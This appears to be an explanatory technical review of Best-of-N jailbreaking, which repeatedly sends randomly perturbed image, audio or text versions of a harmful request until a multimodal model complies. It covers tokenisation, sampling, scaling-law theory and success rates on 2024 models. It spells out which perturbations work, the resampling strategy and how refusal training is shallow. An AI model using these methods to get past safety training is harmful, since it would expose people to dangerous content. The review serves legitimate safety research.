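# Attacks on multimodal language models that combine random outputs with small changes to images and audio

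## How multimodal models read images and sound, and why their replies vary

A multimodal language model takes images, sound or both as input alongside text. A model that takes images is called a vision-language model, and one that takes sound is called an audio-language model. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

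A multimodal model generates its reply partly at random, so the same request can get different replies. An image or recording can also vary slightly in a practically endless number of ways while the request in it stays the same. Some jailbreaks exploit both properties by sending one harmful request many times, each time in a slightly different image or recording, until the model complies despite its refusal training. How often this works depends on how the model turns images and sound into numbers and those numbers into words.

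### From a picture or a recording to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. An image must be converted into vectors of the same length, and most designs do this with two parts placed before the language model. An encoder turns the image into feature vectors, and a small adapter (also called a "merger" or "projector") converts those into the language model's format. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has this layout. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its adapter is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token".

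*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, a Google model. The image measures 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches 14 pixels square, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, and computes a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection gives the remaining 256 vectors the length the language model requires. This process turns about 2.4 million colour values into 256 visual tokens. The model then gives these tokens no special treatment. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), for example, describes the image vectors in Qwen 2.5 VL as sitting in the model's context "like the embedding of any other token".

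Speech is processed in a similar way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts from a waveform of 16,000 sample values per second. The model first computes a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then condenses the frames into vectors that each cover about 160 milliseconds. A three-second spoken request therefore starts as 48,000 sample values and becomes about 300 frames, then about 19 vectors. Other designs compress less. The encoder in *OmniVinci* (2025) turns 30 seconds of sound into 750 vectors, one for every 40 milliseconds.

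Some models have no separate encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 projects patches of raw pixels and 40-millisecond chunks of 640 raw audio samples straight into the language model's vector space. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) examined that model layer by layer and found that its first three layers do the work of an encoder, learning a transformation of the waveform very close to an ordinary spectrogram.

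A few systems convert sound or images into discrete codes, and this rounding would remove some small changes. LongCat-Flash-Omni used such codes for audio input early in training but switched to continuous features in the later stages (*LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses continuous features to understand images and discrete codes to generate them.

### How the model draws a reply

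With the image, the sound and the text all in its context, the model produces its reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score (250,000 tokens, in the case of Qwen3.5-Omni). A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

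where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. The software appends the drawn token to the context, the model scores the vocabulary again, and so on until the reply ends.

Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has four candidate next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last row of the table adds the limiting case.

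| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores and ranking are the same in every row, but unlikely tokens come up more often at higher temperatures. "Deny the request" appears about once in 13 draws at temperature 2, once in 53 at temperature 1, and less than once in a thousand at 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

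One unlikely draw can greatly change a reply, because every later token depends on it. A reply can also change because the image does. Changing the image changes the visual tokens, and therefore the scores from which the model draws. If the context stays the same, the scores stay nearly the same, as explained later, and only the draw varies.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different replies

Commercial systems do not always return the same reply under greedy decoding, although in theory they should. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a model's scores are sums of many terms.

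The order of addition changes from one request to the next because servers process many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on the traffic at that moment, which a user can't control. A different batch size leads to a different order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a common explanation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models, since the computation gives identical results when the server handles identical batches of requests.

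In a test described in the same article, a large Qwen model answered one harmless question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that. When the engineers replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence for their diagnosis, at least on that setup.

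Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only where two candidate tokens have close scores. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated identical requests 50 times on several open models and four kinds of processor. Most token probabilities hardly moved, but roughly 1% varied by as much as five percentage points, and the large shifts fell on tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. This pattern follows from the softmax formula. At temperature 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.001 when p = 0.999. Rounding error will not flip a refusal with probability 0.999, but it might flip one near a tie.

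Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single processor and regard their figures as a lower bound. Large services spread a model over many processors. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) saw the outputs of commercial models vary at temperature 0 and attributed this to distributed computation combined with rounding. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not remove the variation either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that divergences still occurred among thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service, though only at a small number of token positions.

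### Refusal is a shift in probabilities

Refusal training works on the same probabilities. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that after a harmful request the tokens that open a refusal become very likely. It does not install a rule that checks the request and blocks the answer. (Many services put separate filters around the model, but those are other components.)

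*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their counterparts that lacked safety training and found that the two differ mostly over the first few tokens of a reply. In one test, just making a refusal phrase more likely at the start of the reply brought a model without safety training to a similar level of safety. *SafeThinker* (2026) reports that after some early step T₀, the safety-trained model gives the next token approximately the same probability as it did before safety training. A reply that happens to open with something other than a refusal can therefore continue as it would have without that training.

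Suppose that after some harmful request the most likely first token begins a refusal and has a probability of 0.99. Greedy decoding picks it every time, while sampling at temperature 1 picks a different token in one reply out of a hundred. Not all of those replies will be harmful, since the model may refuse in other words, change course a sentence later or produce something useless. The chance of a harmful reply is therefore below 1%, though not necessarily zero. Refusal also usually remains possible during a successful attack. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the opening tokens of a safety disclaimer often stay among the top candidates during a jailbreak.

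A model's safety therefore depends partly on the rule for drawing tokens. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) points out that nearly all jailbreak research tests only greedy decoding, although deployed models typically sample. In its own search for harmful replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate varied with how the decoder cut off unlikely tokens. The shallowness comes from current training methods, which developers can change. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it commits to a reply, and finds that the effect of the training is spread across the whole assessment.

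### Discrete text, continuous signals

Text is made of discrete tokens, so the smallest edit an attacker can make is to swap a character or a token, which a reader can usually see. An attacker can, however, change a pixel or a sound sample by a tiny amount. These values are also discrete, because an image file typically stores each colour channel as one of 256 levels, but the steps are so fine that researchers treat images and audio as continuous.

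If each of the 2.4 million colour values in the 896-by-896 image can rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than a million digits. They all look alike to a person. Most will also give nearly the same scores, so an attacker has fewer separate chances to succeed than the number of images suggests. Still, the attacker cannot run out of new versions, and a developer cannot block them by listing them.

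Sound shows even more clearly than images that people can miss a change to almost every number in a file. Delaying a recording by one sample, a sixteen-thousandth of a second, changes almost every value in the file, but nobody could hear the difference. Raising the volume by 1% changes most sample values but increases the level by less than a tenth of a decibel, and listeners generally need about a whole decibel to notice. The ear separates sound into frequency bands and responds mainly to the energy in each band over a short stretch of time, rather than to individual samples. Loud components also mask faint ones close to them in pitch.

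A spectrogram imitates some of this and discards some of the same detail. Flipping the sign of every audio sample leaves the energy in each band unchanged, so a model that starts from a spectrogram of those energies receives the same input, while a model that takes in raw samples receives a different one. Neither kind of model has a hearing threshold, so a difference too faint for any listener to hear is still included in the computation and can change the scores slightly.

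In research on these attacks, a "perturbation" is any change that leaves the request intelligible. Many perturbations are noticeable, such as a different typeface, a coloured background, faster speech, or music behind the voice.

### Two lines of research that met in 2024

In 2013 and 2014, researchers found that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could control the output of image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes the best-known example, from the paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which a program classified a varied set of pictures correctly, then labelled them all as ostriches after the change. Most of the attacks that followed were white-box, meaning that the attacker uses the model's weights and its gradients, which give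 the direction in which to change each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the replies. Attackers later used the gradient method on vision-language models, whose output can be any text.

The study of random output began separately, with text. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that changing only the decoding settings, such as temperature, can get openly available models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. This is roughly what one would expect if refusal is a matter of probabilities, since training makes some replies unlikely but not impossible, and different settings can make them more likely.

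In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues combined the two in Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends up to N randomly perturbed versions of a request and stops at the first harmful reply. They describe Huang's work as similar to their repeated sampling. Their black-box method needs no gradients or token probabilities, and they applied it to text, images and speech. They attribute its success to combining random sampling with the variation that the perturbations add to the input.

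## Theory: the chance that one of many attempts succeeds

Best-of-N jailbreaking succeeds on a request if any one of its N attempts gets a harmful reply, so it fails only if all N attempts fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability θ, regardless of what happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − θ, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Hence

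P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − θ)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to show how much the number of attempts matters by itself. With θ = 0.01, the chance of success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90, although each attempt is no more effective. When θ is small, (1 − θ)^N is close to e^(−θN), so an attacker needs about 0.7/θ attempts for a 50% chance of success and about 3/θ for a 95% chance. A request with one-tenth the θ therefore needs about ten times as many attempts.

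Researchers normally test an attack on a whole set of requests. If there are K requests and request i has success probability θ_i, the expected attack success rate is the average

ASR@N = (1/K) Σ_i [1 − (1 − θ_i)^N]

Putting the average θ into the formula for one request overestimates ASR@100 when θ varies between requests. For example, if two requests have θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.0001, their average is about 0.05, and a request with that θ would have a 99% chance of breaking within 100 attempts. But the first request almost certainly breaks and the second has about a 1% chance, so the actual ASR@100 is about 50%.

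### Fresh perturbations against resends

The per-attempt success probability θ combines two sources of chance. The attacker draws a perturbed input t at random, and the model then draws its reply at random. Let p_t be the chance of a harmful reply to input t. If the attacker makes a new perturbation for every attempt, θ is the average of p_t over all possible perturbations, weighted by how likely the attacker is to draw each one, so θ = E[p_t]. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − E[p_t])^N.

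An attacker could instead draw one perturbed input and resend it N times. Every attempt then has the same p_t, and the chance that all of them fail is E[(1 − p_t)^N]. The function (1 − p)^N is convex in p, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

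E[(1 − p_t)^N] ≥ (1 − E[p_t])^N

Resending one randomly perturbed input N times is therefore at least as likely to fail as sending N freshly perturbed inputs. The probabilities are equal if N = 1 or if p_t is the same for every perturbation. The more p_t varies, the larger the advantage of fresh perturbations can be.

Suppose one perturbed input in 50 has a 20% chance of success each time it is sent, and the rest have none. The average chance is θ = 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so at least one of 500 fresh perturbations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87%. An attacker who draws one input and resends it 500 times has only about a 2% chance of success, because 49 in 50 inputs never work.

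An attacker can also use a strategy in between, with N perturbations and M replies to each. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives the general formula, which for one request is 1 − (E[(1 − p_t)^M])^N. In the example, 500 attempts divide up as follows.

| Different inputs | Replies to each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 87% |
| 250 | 2 | 84% |
| 50 | 10 | 59% |
| 5 | 100 | 10% |
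| 1 | 500 | 2% |

Even a vulnerable input fails four times in five here, so sampling a second reply to the same input is almost as useful as trying a new input. By the tenth reply, a vulnerable input has usually succeeded, so further replies add little.

At temperature 0, the reply to a fixed input varies only because of rounding error, so p_t is usually close to either 0 or 1. Resending the same input therefore rarely changes the outcome, but the attack can still work because each attempt can use a new random perturbation. If one input in 250 always succeeds and the rest always fail, θ is again 0.004, and the probability that at least one of 500 fresh perturbations succeeds is again about 87%. Formulas based on θ alone give the same result for this case and the earlier one.

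The two examples differ in reliability, which is how often an input that succeeded once succeeds again. Inputs with a high p_t are overrepresented among the successes, so the expected reliability is E[p_t²]/E[p_t]. This is 20% in the first example and 100% in the second, though θ is 0.4% in both. Reliability exceeds θ whenever p_t varies. Hughes and colleagues measured average reliabilities between 15% and 30% at temperature 1, depending on the type of input, which is close to the 20% in the first example.

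Jensen's inequality compares fresh perturbations with resends of one randomly perturbed input, not with resends of the unperturbed input. If the unperturbed input succeeds with probability p_0, at least one of N resends succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_0)^N. Fresh perturbations are therefore better only if their mean success probability, E[p_t], exceeds p_0, which has to be tested empirically. Heavy noise, for example, can lower the mean by often making the request unreadable. If p_0 = 0.01 and E[p_t] = 0.004, the probability that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 99% with plain resends and 87% with fresh perturbations.

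There is some direct evidence that p_t is a property of the input. Biroli added random noise to the vectors that represent a text request inside small open models, and sampled 300 replies to each noisy version. A linear function of the model's internal state, taken after it processed the request but before it generated a reply, accounted for 69% of the variation in success between versions of the same request.

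### Why many exponentials look like a power law

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially in N. Hughes and colleagues found something much slower for whole sets of requests. Their success rates roughly followed

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the type of input. When ASR@N is near 100%, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of requests that remain unbroken. That share therefore follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in N multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−b). An exponential falls far faster. With θ = 0.01, the chance that a request survives 100 attempts is 37%, and the chance that it survives 1,000 is 0.004%.

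Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. (The title refers to earlier work that found the same power law when language models try many times to solve mathematics problems.) They reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests. They found the exponential for each request and the power law only in the average across requests.

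After N attempts, a request with θ much larger than 1/N has almost certainly broken, and one with θ much smaller than 1/N almost certainly has not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with θ below 1/N. As N grows, this threshold moves towards zero, so the aggregate curve depends on how many requests have θ near zero. If the share with θ below x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−b). Each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with N, but the unbroken share falls more slowly because some requests always have θ well below 1/N.

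Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. If the probability density of θ over requests behaves like C · θ^(b−1) near zero, then for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the aggregate requires a density of this form near zero. The rest of the distribution affects only small N. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, for example, b is 1. If no request has a θ below some positive minimum, there is no power law in the long run and the aggregate is eventually exponential.

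This explains an exception in the original data, where the success rate on Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded against that model within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

The theorems do not explain why θ should have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that test-set designers deliberately include requests of varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a clean power law. If these conjectures are right, the exponent b depends on the test set as much as on the model, and a different set of requests could give a different value.

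### The Beta model

Calculations with this theory require a specific distribution for θ. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1), where α and β are positive parameters. Near θ = 0 the second factor is close to 1, so α corresponds to b in Schaeffer's theorem.

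The Beta distribution makes the average easy to compute. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N simply changes β to β + N, and the integral is a ratio of gamma functions:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+N)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+N)]

For large N, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is close to N^(−α), which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values the average θ is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, but 30% of requests have a θ below 1% and 12% have one below 0.1%. The table compares this mixture with a set of requests that all have the average θ.

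| N | Every request at θ = 9.1% | Beta mixture, exact | Beta mixture, approximate formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | not usable |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The approximation holds only for large N, and at N = 1 it gives a negative success rate. Feng and colleagues correct it for small N by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. In the mixture, once N is large, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 10^(−0.4), or about 40%, of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. After 1,000 attempts, 10.6% of requests remain unbroken, which is close to the 12% with θ below 1/1,000, as expected from the threshold argument.

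The success rate approaches 100% faster when α is larger, because N^(−α) shrinks faster. Feng and colleagues contradict their own formula in a remark on how many attempts a given success rate requires, where they associate a small α with rapidly growing risk. By their formula, an attack that has reached 73.6% after 100 attempts needs about 6,400 attempts in total to reach 95% if α = 0.4, and about 800 if α = 0.8.

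The success rate at N = 1 does not determine α, so an attack that starts with a lower success rate than another can overtake it as N grows. In one of Feng's tests, randomly changing the letters of a text request had a lower success rate than a trained attack model after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen.

### Whether the power law lasts

Two papers from 2026 argue that the power law is at most part of the picture. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for a floor under θ. If θ_min is the lowest value that θ approaches across requests, they show that for large N the unbroken share behaves like

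constant · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN), where μ = −log(1 − θ_min)

If θ_min = 0, the exponential factor disappears, leaving Schaeffer's result with ν in place of b. For any positive θ_min, the exponential factor eventually dominates.

Halder and colleagues link the two cases to the strength of the attack. They sampled many replies to fixed text requests, with and without an added string of characters computed from a model's gradients. Without the string, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model they tested was almost certain to answer many of the requests safely. With it, even the safest requests had only about a 90% chance of a safe reply. At that rate, the chance that all of 100 replies are safe is 0.9^100, or less than 0.003%. Under the same kind of attack, a stronger commercial model stayed close to a power law. Halder and colleagues also derive both cases from a statistical physics model, which agrees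 only qualitatively with real language models.

Biroli offers a different explanation for the exponential. A real test set is finite, so its unbroken share is a sum of finitely many exponentials. Once N is well beyond 1/θ for the hardest request, only that request contributes, and the curve becomes a single exponential. This holds for every test set in which no θ is zero, and it implies that no finite test set can follow a power law indefinitely. Biroli checked the explanation by computing the curve for random subsets of 400 requests. The exponential began at larger N as the subsets grew, as expected if the size of the test set were the cause. However, the check covered random noise on the input, and Halder's computed strings may well create a real floor.

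Biroli's second objection concerns the power law itself. In his model, the chance of a harmful reply to a perturbed input is

p = min(1, exp(−A − h/T))

where A is a barrier that depends on the request, h is a further barrier that varies at random with the perturbation, and T is the temperature. Since h cannot be negative, exp(−A) is a ceiling that no perturbation of the request can exceed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the fitted values imply a ceiling of about 12% for a typical request and an average over perturbations of about 1%. Most perturbed versions are thus nearly useless and a few have a substantial chance, much as in the one-in-50 example.

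If A and the typical size of h vary between requests as Biroli assumes, θ has approximately a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. As θ approaches zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of θ, so very hard requests are rarer than in the Beta model, and the exponent keeps rising roughly in proportion to log N. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The Beta model's exponent also rises at small N (with α = 0.4 and β = 4, from about 0.14 at N = 2 to 0.39 at N = 100), so an early rise alone isn't evidence for the log-normal model. But the Beta model's exponent must then level off at α, and the measured exponent showed no sign of levelling off.

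This is good evidence against a fixed exponent in the models Biroli tested, which were open text models with at most 9 billion parameters. The judge was poor, and a human check found that only 14% of the replies it flagged were harmful. But the exponent also rose under a stricter judge, which agreed with the human check on 79% of its flags. The evidence is less clear for commercial models that take images and sound. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o bent downwards on their plot, which means the success rate rose faster than a power law predicts. That fits a rising exponent, but the bend was subtle and most of their curves were close to straight. The choice between a Beta and a log-normal distribution matters most when someone extrapolates far beyond the number of attempts they have made.

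### When the assumptions fail

All these results assume that attempts on the same request are independent. This is reasonable for fresh perturbations if the attacker draws each one separately and starts a new conversation each time. Within one conversation, earlier refusals would stay in the context and change the probabilities. Resends of one random input are independent only conditional on that input. Across random choices of input, they tend to succeed or fail together, which is why resending does so badly in the one-in-50 example.

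In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses earlier replies to choose the next input. This can raise θ between attempts, which breaks the assumption that θ is constant, so 1 − (1 − θ)^N with the initial θ may be far too low. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such attacks, and Biroli excludes them from his model.

The published evidence for independence is weaker than it may seem. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a standard estimator that uses only the number of successes on each request. It produces a nearly exponential curve whatever the order of the successes, so if they used it for their curves for individual requests, those curves hardly test independence. Biroli's check is more useful, at least for testing whether θ is stable. He measured each request's average success rate in two separate runs, one with 100 perturbations and 300 replies to each, the other with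 10,000 perturbations and one reply to each. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.85 for one Qwen model and 0.96 for another.

Those models were fixed and ran on a researcher's own computers, but a company can update its model during an attack or suspend the attacker's account. If θ changes from one attempt to the next, the chance that all attempts fail is the product of the separate failure probabilities, and the curve need not be exponential. Suspension has a larger effect. Suppose θ = 0.004 and the company detects each failed attempt with probability 1% and blocks the attacker permanently. Even with unlimited planned attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success is θ/(θ + 0.01 × (1 − θ)), or about 29%. Without detection, it would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew.

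In these formulas, ASR@N approaches 100% only because they assume that no request has a θ of exactly zero. If a share z of requests can never succeed, ASR@N levels off at 1 − z. At temperatures above 0, every reply is possible unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens, as many do. At temperature 0, θ is roughly the share of perturbations that lead to a harmful reply, and that share can also be zero.

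Testing cannot settle the question, because even if 10,000 independent attempts on a request all fail, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that θ is below about 0.03%. Up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never succeeded under the stricter ways of judging replies. He keeps these requests in the analysis as cases where θ is too small to measure. Leaving out requests with too few successes would have roughly doubled the estimate of a typical θ for one Llama model, from about 6% to 13%.

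Errors by the judge can make a request look breakable when it never gets a harmful reply. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, such a request has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged replies by hand for this reason. They write that the trend suggests their method may eventually break any request, but that confirming this would take many more attempts.

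## Experiments that repeat a request with random changes to the image or recording

Only experiments can determine the per-attempt success probability θ for a real model. For images and speech, the main figures come from the Best-of-N experiments that Hughes and colleagues ran on models from 2024. Later studies cover newer models, mostly with far fewer attempts per request.

### The Best-of-N loop

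A program runs a Best-of-N attack on one request by repeating four steps:

1. It draws random values for several kinds of change and makes a new image or recording of the request.
2. It sends this version to the model, which samples a reply.
3. It passes the reply to a judge, usually another language model, which decides whether the reply is harmful.
4. It stops if the reply is harmful or if this was attempt N. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.

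The program ignores refusals and draws each new version without regard to the earlier ones, as the independence assumption requires.

For images, Hughes and colleagues wrote the request as text inside a picture. They kept the wording the same but varied the typeface, the size, thickness, colour and position of the letters, the dimensions of the picture, and the coloured blocks in the background. A short fixed text message directed the model to the picture. If the request ran over the edge of the picture, the program drew a new one.

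For speech, people read the requests aloud. The program changed the speed, pitch and volume of each recording and mixed in music, noise and other voices. For text, it scrambled letters within words, switched letters between upper and lower case, and replaced a few characters.

A person can see or hear most of these changes, so the experiments leave open what fainter ones would do.

### Success rates on 2024 models

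Hughes and colleagues used the 159 "standard" requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright and those that come with extra context. They tried each request up to 7,200 times with images, 7,200 times with speech and 10,000 times with text, all at temperature 1. Testing one model with images or speech could therefore produce up to about 1.14 million replies, but the attempts on each request stopped once one succeeded. The researchers switched off the optional safety filter for Google's Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

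GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers then reviewed every one it flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. This is a fairly lenient standard, although they describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

The table gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded within 7,200 attempts. A dash means there is no result for that type of input.

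| Model | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | – |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |
| DiVA | – | – | 87% |

DiVA is an openly available audio-language model built on Llama 3 8B. The speech figure for GPT-4o is for the Realtime API, an OpenAI service that takes in speech and returns speech and text. Hughes and colleagues judged the text and report the result as 72% in their introduction and 71% in their results. One passage of the paper gives the image attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet a success rate of 56% after 500 attempts, which cannot be right if 7,200 attempts reached 33%. The paper's cost table lists 56.6% for the text attack on Sonnet at 500 attempts, so the passage probably uses the text figure by mistake.

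For comparison, when the researchers made each request once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one request in the set and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none.

Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on all six models that took both. The gap ranged from about 4 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 44 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 159 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap on Opus may be due to chance, but the others are too large and consistent for that. Speech attacks had success rates about 10 points higher than text attacks on both Gemini models. On GPT-4o, speech attacks succeeded less often, but the text and speech figures for that model come from different services.

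These gaps may partly reflect differences between the perturbations, not just how well each model guards each type of input. The text attack garbled the words, while the words in the images stayed correctly spelled. Hughes and colleagues also used a low-detail image setting for the two GPT-4o models, which may have made small lettering harder to read. Different image changes could have narrowed or widened the gaps.

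The number of attempts matters more on some models than on others. The attack succeeded on 49% of text requests to GPT-4o within 100 attempts, 74% within 1,000 and 89% within 10,000. On Gemini 1.5 Pro the figures were 11%, 30% and 50%. A test that stopped at 100 attempts would have found more than half of the requests that succeeded on GPT-4o within 10,000, but less than a quarter of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

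Mostly the same requests were hard on every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took. For text, the rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so switching models changed the order only somewhat more than rerunning the attack. Correlations between text, images and speech were moderate. Much of the variation in θ therefore seems to come from the request.

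Combining Best-of-N with other known attacks greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Hughes and colleagues add that the method is similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before they answer.

### One audio change at a time

Hughes and colleagues found the method while testing audio models, after simpler attacks had failed. They had tried Morse code, which the Gemini models recognized only as a series of beeps. They had also played a recording of gunfire or an explosion and asked in text how to use the thing that made the sound, but the models refused to answer.

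They also tested the audio changes one at a time. They read each request in a synthetic voice and changed its pitch, speed, volume or reverberation, or added background noise, music or speech. In other runs, they changed the voice's accent or tone. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, DiVA and GPT-4o, but rate limits meant they could try only 74 of the 159 requests on GPT-4o. No single change raised the success rate by more than about 5 percentage points.

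In the sweeps, very fast speech brought the success rate close to zero, probably because the models could no longer make out the words. Background voices rarely helped, and reverberation made little difference. Noise and music worked best when they were quieter than the request.

The 5-point gain is for one attempt per request, so it can't be compared directly with the 71% that Best-of-N reached on Gemini 1.5 Flash with up to 7,200 attempts per request. Hughes and colleagues also applied 480 random combinations of the audio changes to every request, and no combination succeeded on more than 4% of requests on either Gemini model. One attempt with a combination of changes was therefore not clearly better than one with a single change, and the high success rates came from making thousands of different attempts.

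Combining changes still helps over many attempts. In a shorter test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, varying six properties of the recording gave a higher success rate than varying four. This would be expected if more kinds of change produce more varied inputs.

The same data allow a rough estimate of θ. An analysis of the 480 combinations included about 900 successful attempts. If these came from one pass over all 159 requests, the average chance of success was about 1.2% per attempt. If every request had that chance, 480 attempts at each would break more than 99% of them. In the main experiment, 7,200 attempts left 29% of requests unbroken on Flash and 41% on Pro, so θ must have been far below the average for many requests.

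An attacker would need far fewer attempts with one combination of changes that works on most requests. Hughes and colleagues tried several ways to find one, but none worked. Combining the most promising single changes by hand achieved success rates of at most 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro. A search that added one change at a time raised the success rate on the 60 requests it was tuned on, but not on others. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and varies the best candidates so far, showed no steady improvement.

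The researchers also could not reliably predict which attempts would work. They trained a statistical model on the strength of each audio change and a numerical summary of the original recording. It ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the summary of the recording raised the figure only to 68%. An attacker who uses this method therefore has to start again with each new request.

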